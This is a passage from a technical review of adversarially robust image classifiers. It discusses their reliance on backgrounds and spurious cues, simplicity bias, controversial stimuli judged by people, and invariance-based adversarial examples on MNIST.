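Robust networks are also less accurate, which makes the gaps harder to interpret. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 75.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 56.1% for the one trained with an l2 budget of 5. Any network that is worse at recognising objects might rely more on the background, whether or not robustness training made it worse. But the ResNet-50 with an l∞ budget of 8/255 is slightly less accurate, at 54.5%, and the l∞ networks as a group showed the weaker effect. Lower accuracy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more direct check would compare robust and ordinary networks of similar accuracy, such as the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 1, at 70.4%, and the ordinary ResNet-18, at 69.8%.

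Moayeri and colleagues used two more datasets to try to account for the lower accuracy of robust networks. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur to the whole picture, so the background still matches the object. ObjectNet contains photographs people took of household objects in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Robust and non-robust networks kept roughly the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but robust networks kept a smaller fraction on ObjectNet.

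Their comparison does not fully support their conclusion that adversarial training does harm only when spurious correlations break. ObjectNet's rotations and viewpoints change how the object itself looks, so robust networks may have lost accuracy there for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. Their ImageNet-C test also left out the weather corruptions, which include fog, a known weakness of robust networks.

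In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested pairs of networks on all 15 corruptions, using only pictures that both networks classified correctly before corruption. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 56.9% of the corrupted versions right, and a robust one with an l2 budget of 3 got 48.8%. The robust network therefore lost more accuracy even though the backgrounds still matched.

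Training data may also affect reliance on spurious features more than the training method does. *Corner Cases* (2025) repeats the finding that adversarial training increases this reliance, but it also cites work that ranked ImageNet pictures by their spurious cues and found that training data was the larger factor.

### Spurious cues can raise robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a spurious feature can make a model score better under attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures, usually red for five classes and green for the other five. They then trained ResNet-18s on these pictures with standard training. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the common CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255. In the strongest version, 19 out of 20 pictures had the usual tint for their class.

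The test pictures had the same correlation between tint and class as the training pictures. Networks trained with a stronger correlation did better without an attack and gained even more under attack, where the performance gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large. Brightening or darkening the pictures instead of tinting them gave a similar result.

A small perturbation cannot remove such a strong tint, so an attacked network can still use it to narrow the answer down to five classes. The experiment shows that robust accuracy can rise because a dataset contains a stable spurious cue, so robust accuracy is a poor measure of feature alignment. It does not show that robustness training causes reliance on tints, because the networks had no adversarial training.

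The same thing happened with real backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues retrained their robust networks on ImageNet-9 images with either matching or random backgrounds, then tested each network on the same kind of image. Accuracy was always higher with matching backgrounds than with random ones, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

### More shape, less texture, more background

Robust networks' greater reliance on backgrounds may seem to conflict with evidence that they seem more human-like in favoring shape over texture. Chen and colleagues compared three pairs of ordinary and robust ImageNet networks on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the robust networks chose the shape 67% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the ordinary networks.

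Other tests gave similar results. On silhouettes, the robust ResNet-50 was right 22.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the ordinary one. When Chen and colleagues cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps local textures, the ordinary network was right 58.0% of the time and the robust one 34.5%.

The two sets of results are compatible because texture and background are different features. A modest perturbation can overwhelm fine texture, but not the outline of a bird or the open water behind it. Adversarial training can therefore make a network rely less on texture and more on both shape and background. Better performance on silhouettes shows that a network can use shape, but silhouettes have no misleading background, so they don't test whether the network relies on the object when the background suggests a different class.

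Chen and colleagues also found that the robust networks' filters were mostly smoother, which helps block pixel noise, and that their individual neurons more often detected simple colours and textures than whole objects. A network can therefore rely more on shape than on texture overall, even though few of its individual neurons do.

### When l∞ training reduces reliance on spurious features

In an appendix, Moayeri and colleagues also tested Wide ResNet-50s. As before, l2 training increased reliance on backgrounds, and at a budget of 5 the ImageNet-9 gap was 50% larger than with ordinary training. Unexpectedly, l∞ training sometimes seemed to reduce this reliance. Lower accuracy could explain some of the smaller gaps, since a weaker network has less accuracy to lose, but Moayeri and colleagues did not explain the rest.

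Their linear model cannot produce such a reduction, because ordinary training in that model already gives spurious features no weight. Real networks can rely on spurious features after ordinary training. *Noise or Signal* found that ordinary ImageNet networks depend on backgrounds even when the object is visible, and that a suitably chosen background could make them misclassify 87.5% of pictures.

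*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a case where ordinary training does use the spurious feature. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature is Gaussian. The proper feature's mean always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has that sign with probability ζ and the opposite sign otherwise. Both features are noisy, so the most accurate classifier on the training data uses both.

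Wang and colleagues measure how easily a classifier can use a feature to tell the classes apart by the feature's separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ is the feature's mean and Σ its covariance. Separability is high when the two class means are far apart relative to the noise. To simplify the mathematics, they fit one linear classifier to clean data, attack the data using that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the attacked data. They compare the two classifiers on balanced test data, where the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

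When the spurious feature was more separable than the proper one and nearly always matched the label, both l2 and l∞ perturbations made the second classifier worse on the balanced data. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues. But l∞ perturbations often improved the classifier when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the proper feature was more separable.

Suppose the proper feature averages 1 in the direction of the label. A spurious feature of size 1 that matches the label 60% of the time averages only 0.2. An l∞ attack of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, so the proper feature loses a tenth of its signal and the spurious feature loses half. Training on the attacked data should therefore tend to shift a classifier towards the proper feature.

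At a match rate of 95%, the spurious feature's average is 0.9, and the same attack removes about a ninth of it, so the balance between the two features hardly changes. If the spurious feature is also twice as large, its average is 1.8 and it loses only an eighteenth. The proper feature then loses a larger share than the spurious one, so the classifier shifts towards the spurious feature.

An l2 attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight. A moderately correlated spurious feature has little weight, so the attacker barely changes it and mainly weakens the proper feature. This fits the finding that the benefit appeared under l∞ perturbations but not consistently under l2.

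Wang and colleagues found that robustness training can either raise or lower reliance on a spurious feature, depending on the norm, how often the feature matches the label, and how easy the feature is to read (its separability). This may explain the mixed l∞ results on photographs, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The experiments used only artificial data with two features and linear classifiers, although ordinary adversarial training gave similar results to the two-step version. Wang and colleagues note that separability is hard to measure in real data, so it is not yet easy to predict whether robustness training will raise or lower this reliance for a given image dataset.

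### Simplicity bias

The linear analyses assume that training finds the best weights for its objective. Neural networks may not find them, because they tend to learn simple features first and may never learn the others, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that separates white swans from bears by colour. It is right about nearly every animal except polar bears, so it may never learn the animals' shapes.

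Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could measure how complex each feature is. In a "linear" feature, positive values mean one class and negative values the other, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so a classifier must switch its answer four times, and a "7-slab" feature requires six switches. Every feature in the main datasets predicts the label perfectly by itself.

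They also made an image version. Each image places a handwritten digit from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above a car for one class and a one above a truck for the other. The digit is the simpler feature.

To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values between inputs so that it no longer predicted the label. If the network's answers stayed the same, the network was ignoring that feature. After ordinary training, the networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when it was a single linear feature alongside 249 slab features. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed only 95% accuracy and the 7-slab features allowed 100%, but the networks still used only the linear feature and stayed at about 95%.

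Adversarial training should encourage a classifier to use the complex features too, because an l2 attacker has to divide its budget among all the features the classifier combines. Shah and colleagues tested this with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features, and gave the 7-slab features three times the margin between classes. A classifier that uses only the 5-slab features can withstand l2 perturbations of up to 0.30, and one that uses all twenty can withstand about 0.62.

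At budgets of up to 0.25, networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to classify every input correctly, with and without an attack. But shuffling the complex 7-slab features did not affect them, so they had become robust by combining several simple features. At budgets of 0.30 and above, only a classifier that used the complex features could have succeeded, and the trained networks did no better than guessing.

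In Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, the adversarial objective itself rewards spurious features, whereas in this experiment it rewards the neglected features but the training procedure does not find them. Larger networks could be trained with somewhat larger budgets, so optimisation is part of the difficulty, though widening them further to 2,000 units did not help.

On the joined pictures, adversarial training with an l∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. According to Shah and colleagues, the networks still ignored the photographs. Their table lists accuracy of about 50% with the photographs shuffled, which would mean that the networks depended on them, but the column is probably mislabelled and refers to shuffled digits.

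Even if the text is right, this result is weaker evidence of simplicity bias than the slab experiment. Even the most robust networks misclassify many CIFAR-10 pictures at the usual budget of 8/255, and a budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times larger. An l∞ attacker can also alter both the photograph and the digit at full strength at once. A network would have gained little robustness from the photographs, so ignoring them may have been the best way to meet the training objective.

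Simple features need not be spurious. In the joined pictures, neither half is more correct, and in some photographs a plain object may be easier to learn than its cluttered background. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. When the spurious feature is the simpler one, as with open water behind a bird, robustness training could leave a network dependent on the water even if relying on the bird would make it more robust.

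Simplicity bias is also less fixed than experiments by Shah and colleagues suggested in 2020. They found that switching between four standard activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers, did not reduce it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) learned new activation functions and tested them on similar combinations of digits and photographs. One made networks rely more on the digits and another made them rely more on the photographs, although accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data in which only the photographs predicted the label.

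Reducing simplicity bias may not improve every kind of robustness at once. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied this bias in CLIP models and found that the best amount for adversarial robustness differed from the best amount for accuracy under distribution shift.

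## Do robust image classifiers draw category boundaries where people do?

A classifier can agree with people on almost every ordinary photograph while using different features. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals use SLR cameras for wild animals. Changing the background would not reveal that the network relies on these traces, and an experimenter might never think of changing the camera. Golan and colleagues therefore searched automatically for "controversial stimuli", images on which two models confidently disagree, and asked people what the images showed.

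When two models classify an input differently, a person's answer can match at most one of them, so it counts against at least one. In the two-feature task, the object-only classifier and the classifier with the largest robust margin agree on both training inputs. They disagree on (1, −4), where the object indicates one class and the background indicates the other. A person who goes by the object would choose the same class as the object-only classifier.

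For two models A and B and two classes a and b, Golan and colleagues score an image x by

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\; 1-p_A(b\mid x),\; p_B(b\mid x),\; 1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if A assigns a high probability to a and a low probability to b, while B does the reverse. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted an image only if its score reached 0.75.

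People judge the finished image when it is a controversial stimulus, so these stimuli, unlike adversarial examples, don't depend on the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout a small ball around the original image. They can also distinguish between models that ordinary data can't. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models' predictions of how alike two faces look. Layers from different models made similar predictions on random faces, but on controversial faces each layer's predictions were clearly distinct from every other model's.

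### Robust and standard models on small images

Golan and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits and to CIFAR-10. Thirty people judged 720 controversial digit images and 100 ordinary ones, and sixty people judged controversial and ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so a person could report several classes or none. The table gives the average correlation between a model's judgements and a person's.

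| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: four networks without adversarial training | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Digits: l∞ training, ε = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Digits: l2 training, ε = 2 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Digits: best generative classifier | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10: three networks without adversarial training | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10: l∞ training, ε = 8/255 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
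| CIFAR-10: l2 training, ε = 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10: partly generative classifier | 0.35 | 0.83 |

On CIFAR-10, the robust networks predicted people's judgements of controversial images much better than the standard networks, but did worse on ordinary images. On digits, the l2 network beat all four standard networks, while the l∞ network was no better than them. One of the four, which had also trained on pictures without digits, scored 0.50, slightly better than the l∞ network.

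The robust networks' advantage comes partly from how the images are made. Faint changes to the starting noise are enough to get the intended output from a standard network, so most of the visible structure in the final image comes from the changes needed for the robust network. The comparison is still informative because that structure could have been meaningless to people, but they tended to see the class that the robust network assigned.

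The partly generative CIFAR-10 classifier learns the distribution of images as well as their labels. A standard network with the same architecture scored only 0.16. The difference fits the view that a training objective other than local robustness can bring a model closer to people. However, Golan and colleagues note that the generative objective also makes the classifier more robust to attacks, so the result does not show whether the objective itself or the added robustness is responsible.

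Reznik and colleagues report that people often could not recognise anything in the images on which two robust models disagreed. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte explains that two models with conflicting answers cannot both be right but can both be wrong. If one model classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, but people recognise nothing in it, the image reveals a weakness in both models.

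We can infer little from this weakness about the boundary between 3 and 7. Classifiers learn to tell classes apart, and few learn to recognise that an image contains no object. People's answers are also harder to interpret when there is nothing to see. In pilot runs of the CIFAR-10 experiment, some participants rated every class at zero for every unnatural image. Golan and colleagues then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one class, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise.

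### Controversial images for ImageNet classifiers

To get images that people could classify, Reznik, Golan and colleagues searched through the inputs of BigGAN, a network trained to generate ImageNet-like pictures, rather than changing pixels directly. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a description of the desired class into a picture. The search adjusted those 128 numbers and two more that set the mixture of two target classes. It also limited the length of the vector formed by the 128 numbers to 11.5, just above the typical length during BigGAN's training, to keep the inputs similar to those it was trained on.

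For classifiers f and g with target classes A and B, the search minimised

$$L(u) = -\log f(A \mid x(u)) - \log g(B \mid x(u))$$

where u is the list of 130 numbers and x(u) is the picture it produces. The loss approaches zero only if the first classifier is nearly certain of A and the second is nearly certain of B.

The search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. In each round it drew 22 candidate lists from a Gaussian distribution, scored the resulting pictures, and moved and reshaped the distribution towards the better candidates. It ran for at most 500 rounds. CMA-ES doesn't use gradients, so a classifier cannot seem resistant just because its gradients are uninformative.

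The four classifiers were all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an l∞ budget of 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the picture. ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers, which divide the picture into patches and learn how to combine information from them.

Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. For each of the six pairs of classifiers and each ordered pair of classes, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial pictures. This gave 1,008 pictures, 168 for each pair of classifiers.

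Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, and each picture received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit. Reznik and colleagues treated the higher-scoring of the two classes as the classifier's answer.

### What the participants chose

Each classifier was a target for 504 pictures, half of the total. For each classifier, the table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack and how often its answers on those pictures matched an individual participant's choice.

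| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Match with participants' choices | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |

None of the match rates differed significantly from the 50% expected from random guessing. The majority vote of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a participant's choice far better, matching it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

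To check whether agreement was low because people were guessing at ambiguous pictures, Reznik and colleagues looked separately at pictures that all ten people put in the same class. The classifiers still matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority vote of other people matched them more than 92% of the time.

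The last column of the table reflects how strongly people and classifiers preferred one class. For each participant, Reznik and colleagues ranked the pictures by the participant's confidence and separately by the difference between the classifier's scores for the two classes. They gave each rank a plus or minus sign according to the chosen class, multiplied the two signed ranks for each picture, and summed the products. They then divided the sum by its largest possible value to get a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relationship.

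Suppose a participant's signed ranks for three pictures are +3, −1 and +2, and a classifier's are +3, +1 and −2. They agree on only one picture, but the score is (9 − 1 − 4)/14 ≈ 0.29 because that is the picture where both are most confident. In the experiment, the two convolutional networks scored significantly above zero, so their disagreements with people tended to be weaker than their agreements. The scores were still low, and the differences between the four classifiers were not significant.

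### How much a score of 50% shows

The two classifiers behind each picture always disagree, so a participant's choice matches exactly one of them. The two match rates for a pair therefore add up to 100%, and the average over the four classifiers has to be about 50% whatever people choose. The same holds for that average on just the unanimous pictures or just the confident answers. Two classifiers that each agreed with people on 99% of BigGAN's pictures could still produce this 50% average, because the search selects the rare pictures on which one of them is wrong.

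However, one classifier could have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating participants who followed one classifier's preferences and disagreed with each other about as much as real people do. That classifier matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures built to target it. If one of the four classifiers had matched people's choices this often in the real experiment, the other three would have averaged about 38%.

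Match rates were close to an even split for every pair, ranging from 42.1% to 57.9%. No classifier was clearly better than the others, and Swin-L did no better than ResNet-101 despite its robust accuracy being 20 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that each of the four classifiers makes confident errors on pictures that people classify consistently. It does not show how common such pictures are or how much closer to people a classifier would have to be to avoid these errors.

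### Pictures built to target other models

Reznik and colleagues also tested each of the four classifiers on pictures that set two of the others against each other, where scores don't have to average 50%. The classifiers matched people's choices between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, did significantly better than either transformer. Much of the disagreement with people on pictures that target a classifier therefore seems specific to that classifier. Studies of model metamers, images built to produce nearly the same internal responses in one model as a natural input, have found similar model-specific effects.

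Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of such models, leaving out any built on the models that had generated the pictures. On average, the classifiers matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, so the classifiers were on average a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement between two people.

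The 17 classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. If robustness training largely determined which features a model uses, we would expect robust models to agree more often. But some of the disagreement must come from the choice of pictures, because each picture is one that two robust models classify differently.

The choice of pictures also makes the comparison with people somewhat unfair to the classifiers. The 17 classifiers resemble the four targeted ones in architecture and training, so they probably share some of the errors the search found. Nobody searched for pictures that exploit an individual participant's peculiarities. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have such peculiarities, which are hard to find because an experimenter cannot run thousands of searches on a person. The 14-percentage-point gap therefore applies to pictures chosen to be hard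 for robust classifiers, and would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

People become less consistent on pictures near a network's category boundary. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digit images along such boundaries and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people, whose answers differed widely. Networks' boundaries seem to lie partly in regions that people also find ambiguous, which is weaker alignment than having boundaries in the same place. Reznik and colleagues allow for human ambiguity by comparing models with the agreement between people. Ambiguity cannot explain all the disagreement between models and people, because some of it occurs on pictures that people labelled unanimously.

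The two-choice task raises a different problem, because people who recognise neither option still have to pick one. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that measured agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depends heavily on which images and answer options the experimenters choose. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, people who saw neither a lion nor a container ship might all have picked the ship because the picture was blue. This could raise agreement between people without any of them recognising a ship, but it is less likely to explain the answers that participants called certain.

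The experiment also does not identify which features caused the disagreements. BigGAN's pictures can mix the shapes, textures and typical backgrounds of two classes, so a classifier that relied on the sea in the background and one that relied on an unusual hull shape could both disagree with people. Reznik and colleagues measured alignment with human categories, which is evidence about feature alignment only to the extent that people judged these pictures by proper features.

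### Does more robustness bring more agreement?

Across the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between a classifier's agreement with people and its robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or size, with rank correlations from −0.31 to 0.15. They concluded that further gains in l∞ robustness on RobustBench should not be expected to improve human alignment by themselves.

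The evidence for this is limited. With 17 models, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.5 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models' robust accuracy also ranged only from 38.8% to 61.4%, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network would score close to zero.

All 21 classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested were robust, and all came from work on l∞ perturbations of 4/255. The study supports its title, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, but without ordinary networks for comparison it cannot show whether robustness training narrows the gap between classifiers and people. An ordinary network might have matched people's choices on the same pictures 55% of the time, which would mean that robustness training had closed much of the gap, or 70% of the time, which would mean that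 it had closed none.

A simple next step would be to test ordinary versions of the same architectures on the 1,008 pictures. The search could also look for pictures that a robust network and its ordinary counterpart classify differently. Because the search changes BigGAN's inputs rather than individual pixels, it has much less freedom to add faint patterns, so people could not agree with the robust network merely because the ordinary one was easier to fool with noise.

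### Comparisons with ordinary networks

Other studies have made the comparison with a different measure and different images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, such as silhouettes, sketches and pictures with low contrast. They compared people and models by error consistency:

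$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here o is the share of pictures that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were independent. The correction matters because two observers who are each right on 95% of pictures have an o of at least 90%, even if they never get the same picture wrong.

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) used these pictures and judgements to compare ordinary networks with versions trained at an l∞ budget of 4/255. XCiT-S12 is a transformer and the other two are convolutional networks.

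| Network | Training | Error consistency with people | Accuracy by shape when texture conflicts | Accuracy at low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.179 | 17.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.247 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.192 | 18.3% | 82.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.240 | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | Ordinary | 0.195 | 25.6% | 98.9% |
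| XCiT-S12 | Adversarial | 0.241 | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| People | | | 77.6% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training raised error consistency in all three networks. The robust Wide ResNet and XCiT networks come from the same published collections as four of the 17 classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested. Robustness training may therefore have brought those classifiers closer to people than their ordinary versions, though a large gap remained on the controversial pictures.

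A model's accuracy limits how high its error consistency with people (κ) can go, so κ can rise without the model's features becoming more similar to people's. The ordinary XCiT-S12 gets 98.9% of low-contrast pictures right and people get 66.1% right, so the model makes too few errors to share many with people. If all those pictures formed a single test, κ could be at most about 0.04. The robust version gets 47.6% right, which raises the limit to about 0.64, so some of XCiT-S12's gain in κ may come from making more errors. This explanation works less well for ResNet-50, because adversarial training moves its low-contrast accuracy further from people's and lowers its limit from about 0.55 to 0.35.

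Robust networks also failed in the low-contrast tests, where people mostly succeeded, as the earlier results on fog would suggest. Geirhos and colleagues found the same tendency in five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training. More adversarial training made the networks favour shape more, but also made them more vulnerable to random distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%. So whether adversarial training makes a network more like people depends on the pictures used to compare them.

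Reznik and colleagues suggest using generative classifiers instead, because these classifiers' objective also applies to pictures outside the small balls around training images. Jaini and colleagues found that the errors of such classifiers match people's more closely, but nobody has yet tested whether this also holds on controversial ImageNet pictures, including ones built to target the generative classifiers themselves.

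## When a small perturbation changes the correct answer

The BigGAN images did not have to be close to any photograph, but robust classifiers can also give different answers from people inside the ball around an ordinary input, where a certificate or high robust accuracy seems to guarantee correct answers. In the two-feature task, this happened when a perturbation within the budget changed the object's class but the classifier's answer stayed the same. The same over-invariance can occur with images.

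Researchers call an input that exposes this error an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary one.

### Different pictures with identical outputs

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for over-invariance in networks without adversarial training and set no limit on the size of the change. They built an invertible classifier, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which one can compute the image again. Some of the numbers, z_s, are the class scores, and the classifier's answer ignores the rest, z_n. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards:

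$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$$

The new image gets exactly the same scores as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it looks like the second image. The classifier's ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so it was not unusually weak. A gradient search found similar pairs for an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because it does little to make a network use further evidence once it can predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each handwritten digit in the MNIST training set, with its position indicating the class. On test digits without the pixel, their invertible network had an error rate of 57.1%. Adding a loss term that penalises class information in the outputs that the classifier ignores reduced the error rate to 34.7%.

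Ordinary networks are over-invariant on photographs in other ways too. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes continuous paths between very different images along which a network's confidence hardly changes.

Without a limit on the size of the change, however, any ordinary mistake can count as over-invariance. If a classifier labels a 3 as an 8, that 3 is an invariance-based example for every correctly classified 8. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues therefore allowed only changes up to a fixed size.

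### Drawing a new digit within the budget

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier that shows how the correct label can change inside the ball. The classifier rounds every pixel to black or white before it classifies the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy, and a change of less than about 0.5 rarely affects the rounded picture. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes in grey, at a brightness of 0.4, people see a 4, but rounding removes the added strokes and restores the original 1.

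Tramèr and colleagues automated the drawing with a program that searched the training digits of other classes for one that looked similar to each of 100 test digits. The program could rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, and shear or resize them. For the l∞ norm, it then moved each pixel's value in the test digit towards the matching digit's value by as much as the perturbation limit allowed. For the l0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, it grouped the differences into clusters and kept only those needed to make a convincing new digit. Successful l0 changes altered 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

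Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 55% | – |
| l∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Careless labelling cannot explain these changes, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The 55% figure is uncertain, though, because the paper also reports that people kept the original label on 34 digits and reached no agreement on 18, which adds up to 107 digits out of 100. The 2019 paper gives 55 successes in its table but 48 in its text, and 48 would bring the total to 100.

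### How the classifiers answered

The program did not use a classifier, so Tramèr and colleagues could test several classifiers on the same digits. The table includes only digits for which people had changed their answer, and shows how often each classifier gave the new label.

| Classifier | l0 | l∞, ε = 0.3 | l∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, l∞, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
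| Adversarial training, l2, ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS, a generative classifier | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, the same with rounded pixels | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one on all three sets. The l∞-trained network had a robust accuracy of 92% at its training budget of 0.3, yet it still gave the original label to every digit whose correct class had changed within that budget. The generative classifiers were also over-invariant, which counts against the hope that modelling the whole image is enough to match human category boundaries.

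The samples are small. The program succeeded on only about 21 digits at ε = 0.3, so the ordinary network's 33% is about seven digits. The ordinary network also missed two thirds of the changes, so adversarial training made an existing weakness worse.

A further experiment by Tramèr and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a series of networks with l∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even budgets below 0.1 made the networks more over-invariant than an ordinary one. The networks were also over-invariant to perturbations too large for them to resist reliably. A network trained at ε = 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at ε = 0.3, but it missed more class changes of that size than the ordinary network did.

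For 87% of test digits, the study's certified classifier provably gives the original label under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People changed their answers on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a classifier that never changed its answer would agree with them about as often. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even when the alteration has made that label wrong.

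### Why ordinary test data hide the problem

Classifiers can do well on unaltered digits by using predictive features that are too robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST, a high count is fairly good evidence for an 8, and an l∞ change of 0.4 can leave the count unchanged, but having many bright pixels isn't what makes a digit an 8. A classifier can rely on such a feature without losing accuracy on the test set because MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, and few of them lie between two classes.

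If a classifier relied only on the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, it would have to change its answer when those strokes changed. Over-invariance is therefore evidence about the classifier's feature alignment as well as its errors.

Researchers who know which features are irrelevant can vary them during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before each attack. The resulting networks agreed with people more often. They were also harder to train to withstand large perturbation budgets, as we would expect if that robustness had partly depended on the digits' regular positions. At large budgets, they were still more over-invariant than the ordinary network.

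### Why no single budget fits every input

Tramèr and colleagues define the distance from an input x to the nearest change of meaning as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\, \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\}$$

where y is the correct label of x, O gives the correct label of any input, and ⊥ stands for inputs that show no class at all. A model that is robust at x with a budget above ε*(x) must be wrong somewhere in the ball. With a smaller budget, the model may still change its answer just outside the ball, where the correct answer has stayed the same.

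Suppose each input is a single number, and the correct class is positive above 0 and negative below it. The training inputs are 1 and −5, which are 1 and 5 away from the class boundary. With a perturbation budget of 2, a robust model must answer "positive" everywhere from −1 to 3 and "negative" everywhere from −7 to −3. It is then wrong on every input between −1 and 0. It may also switch its answer at −2.8, which would make it wrong at −2.5. The robustness requirement allows this second error because −2.5 is more than 2 away from −5, even though both inputs have the same correct class.

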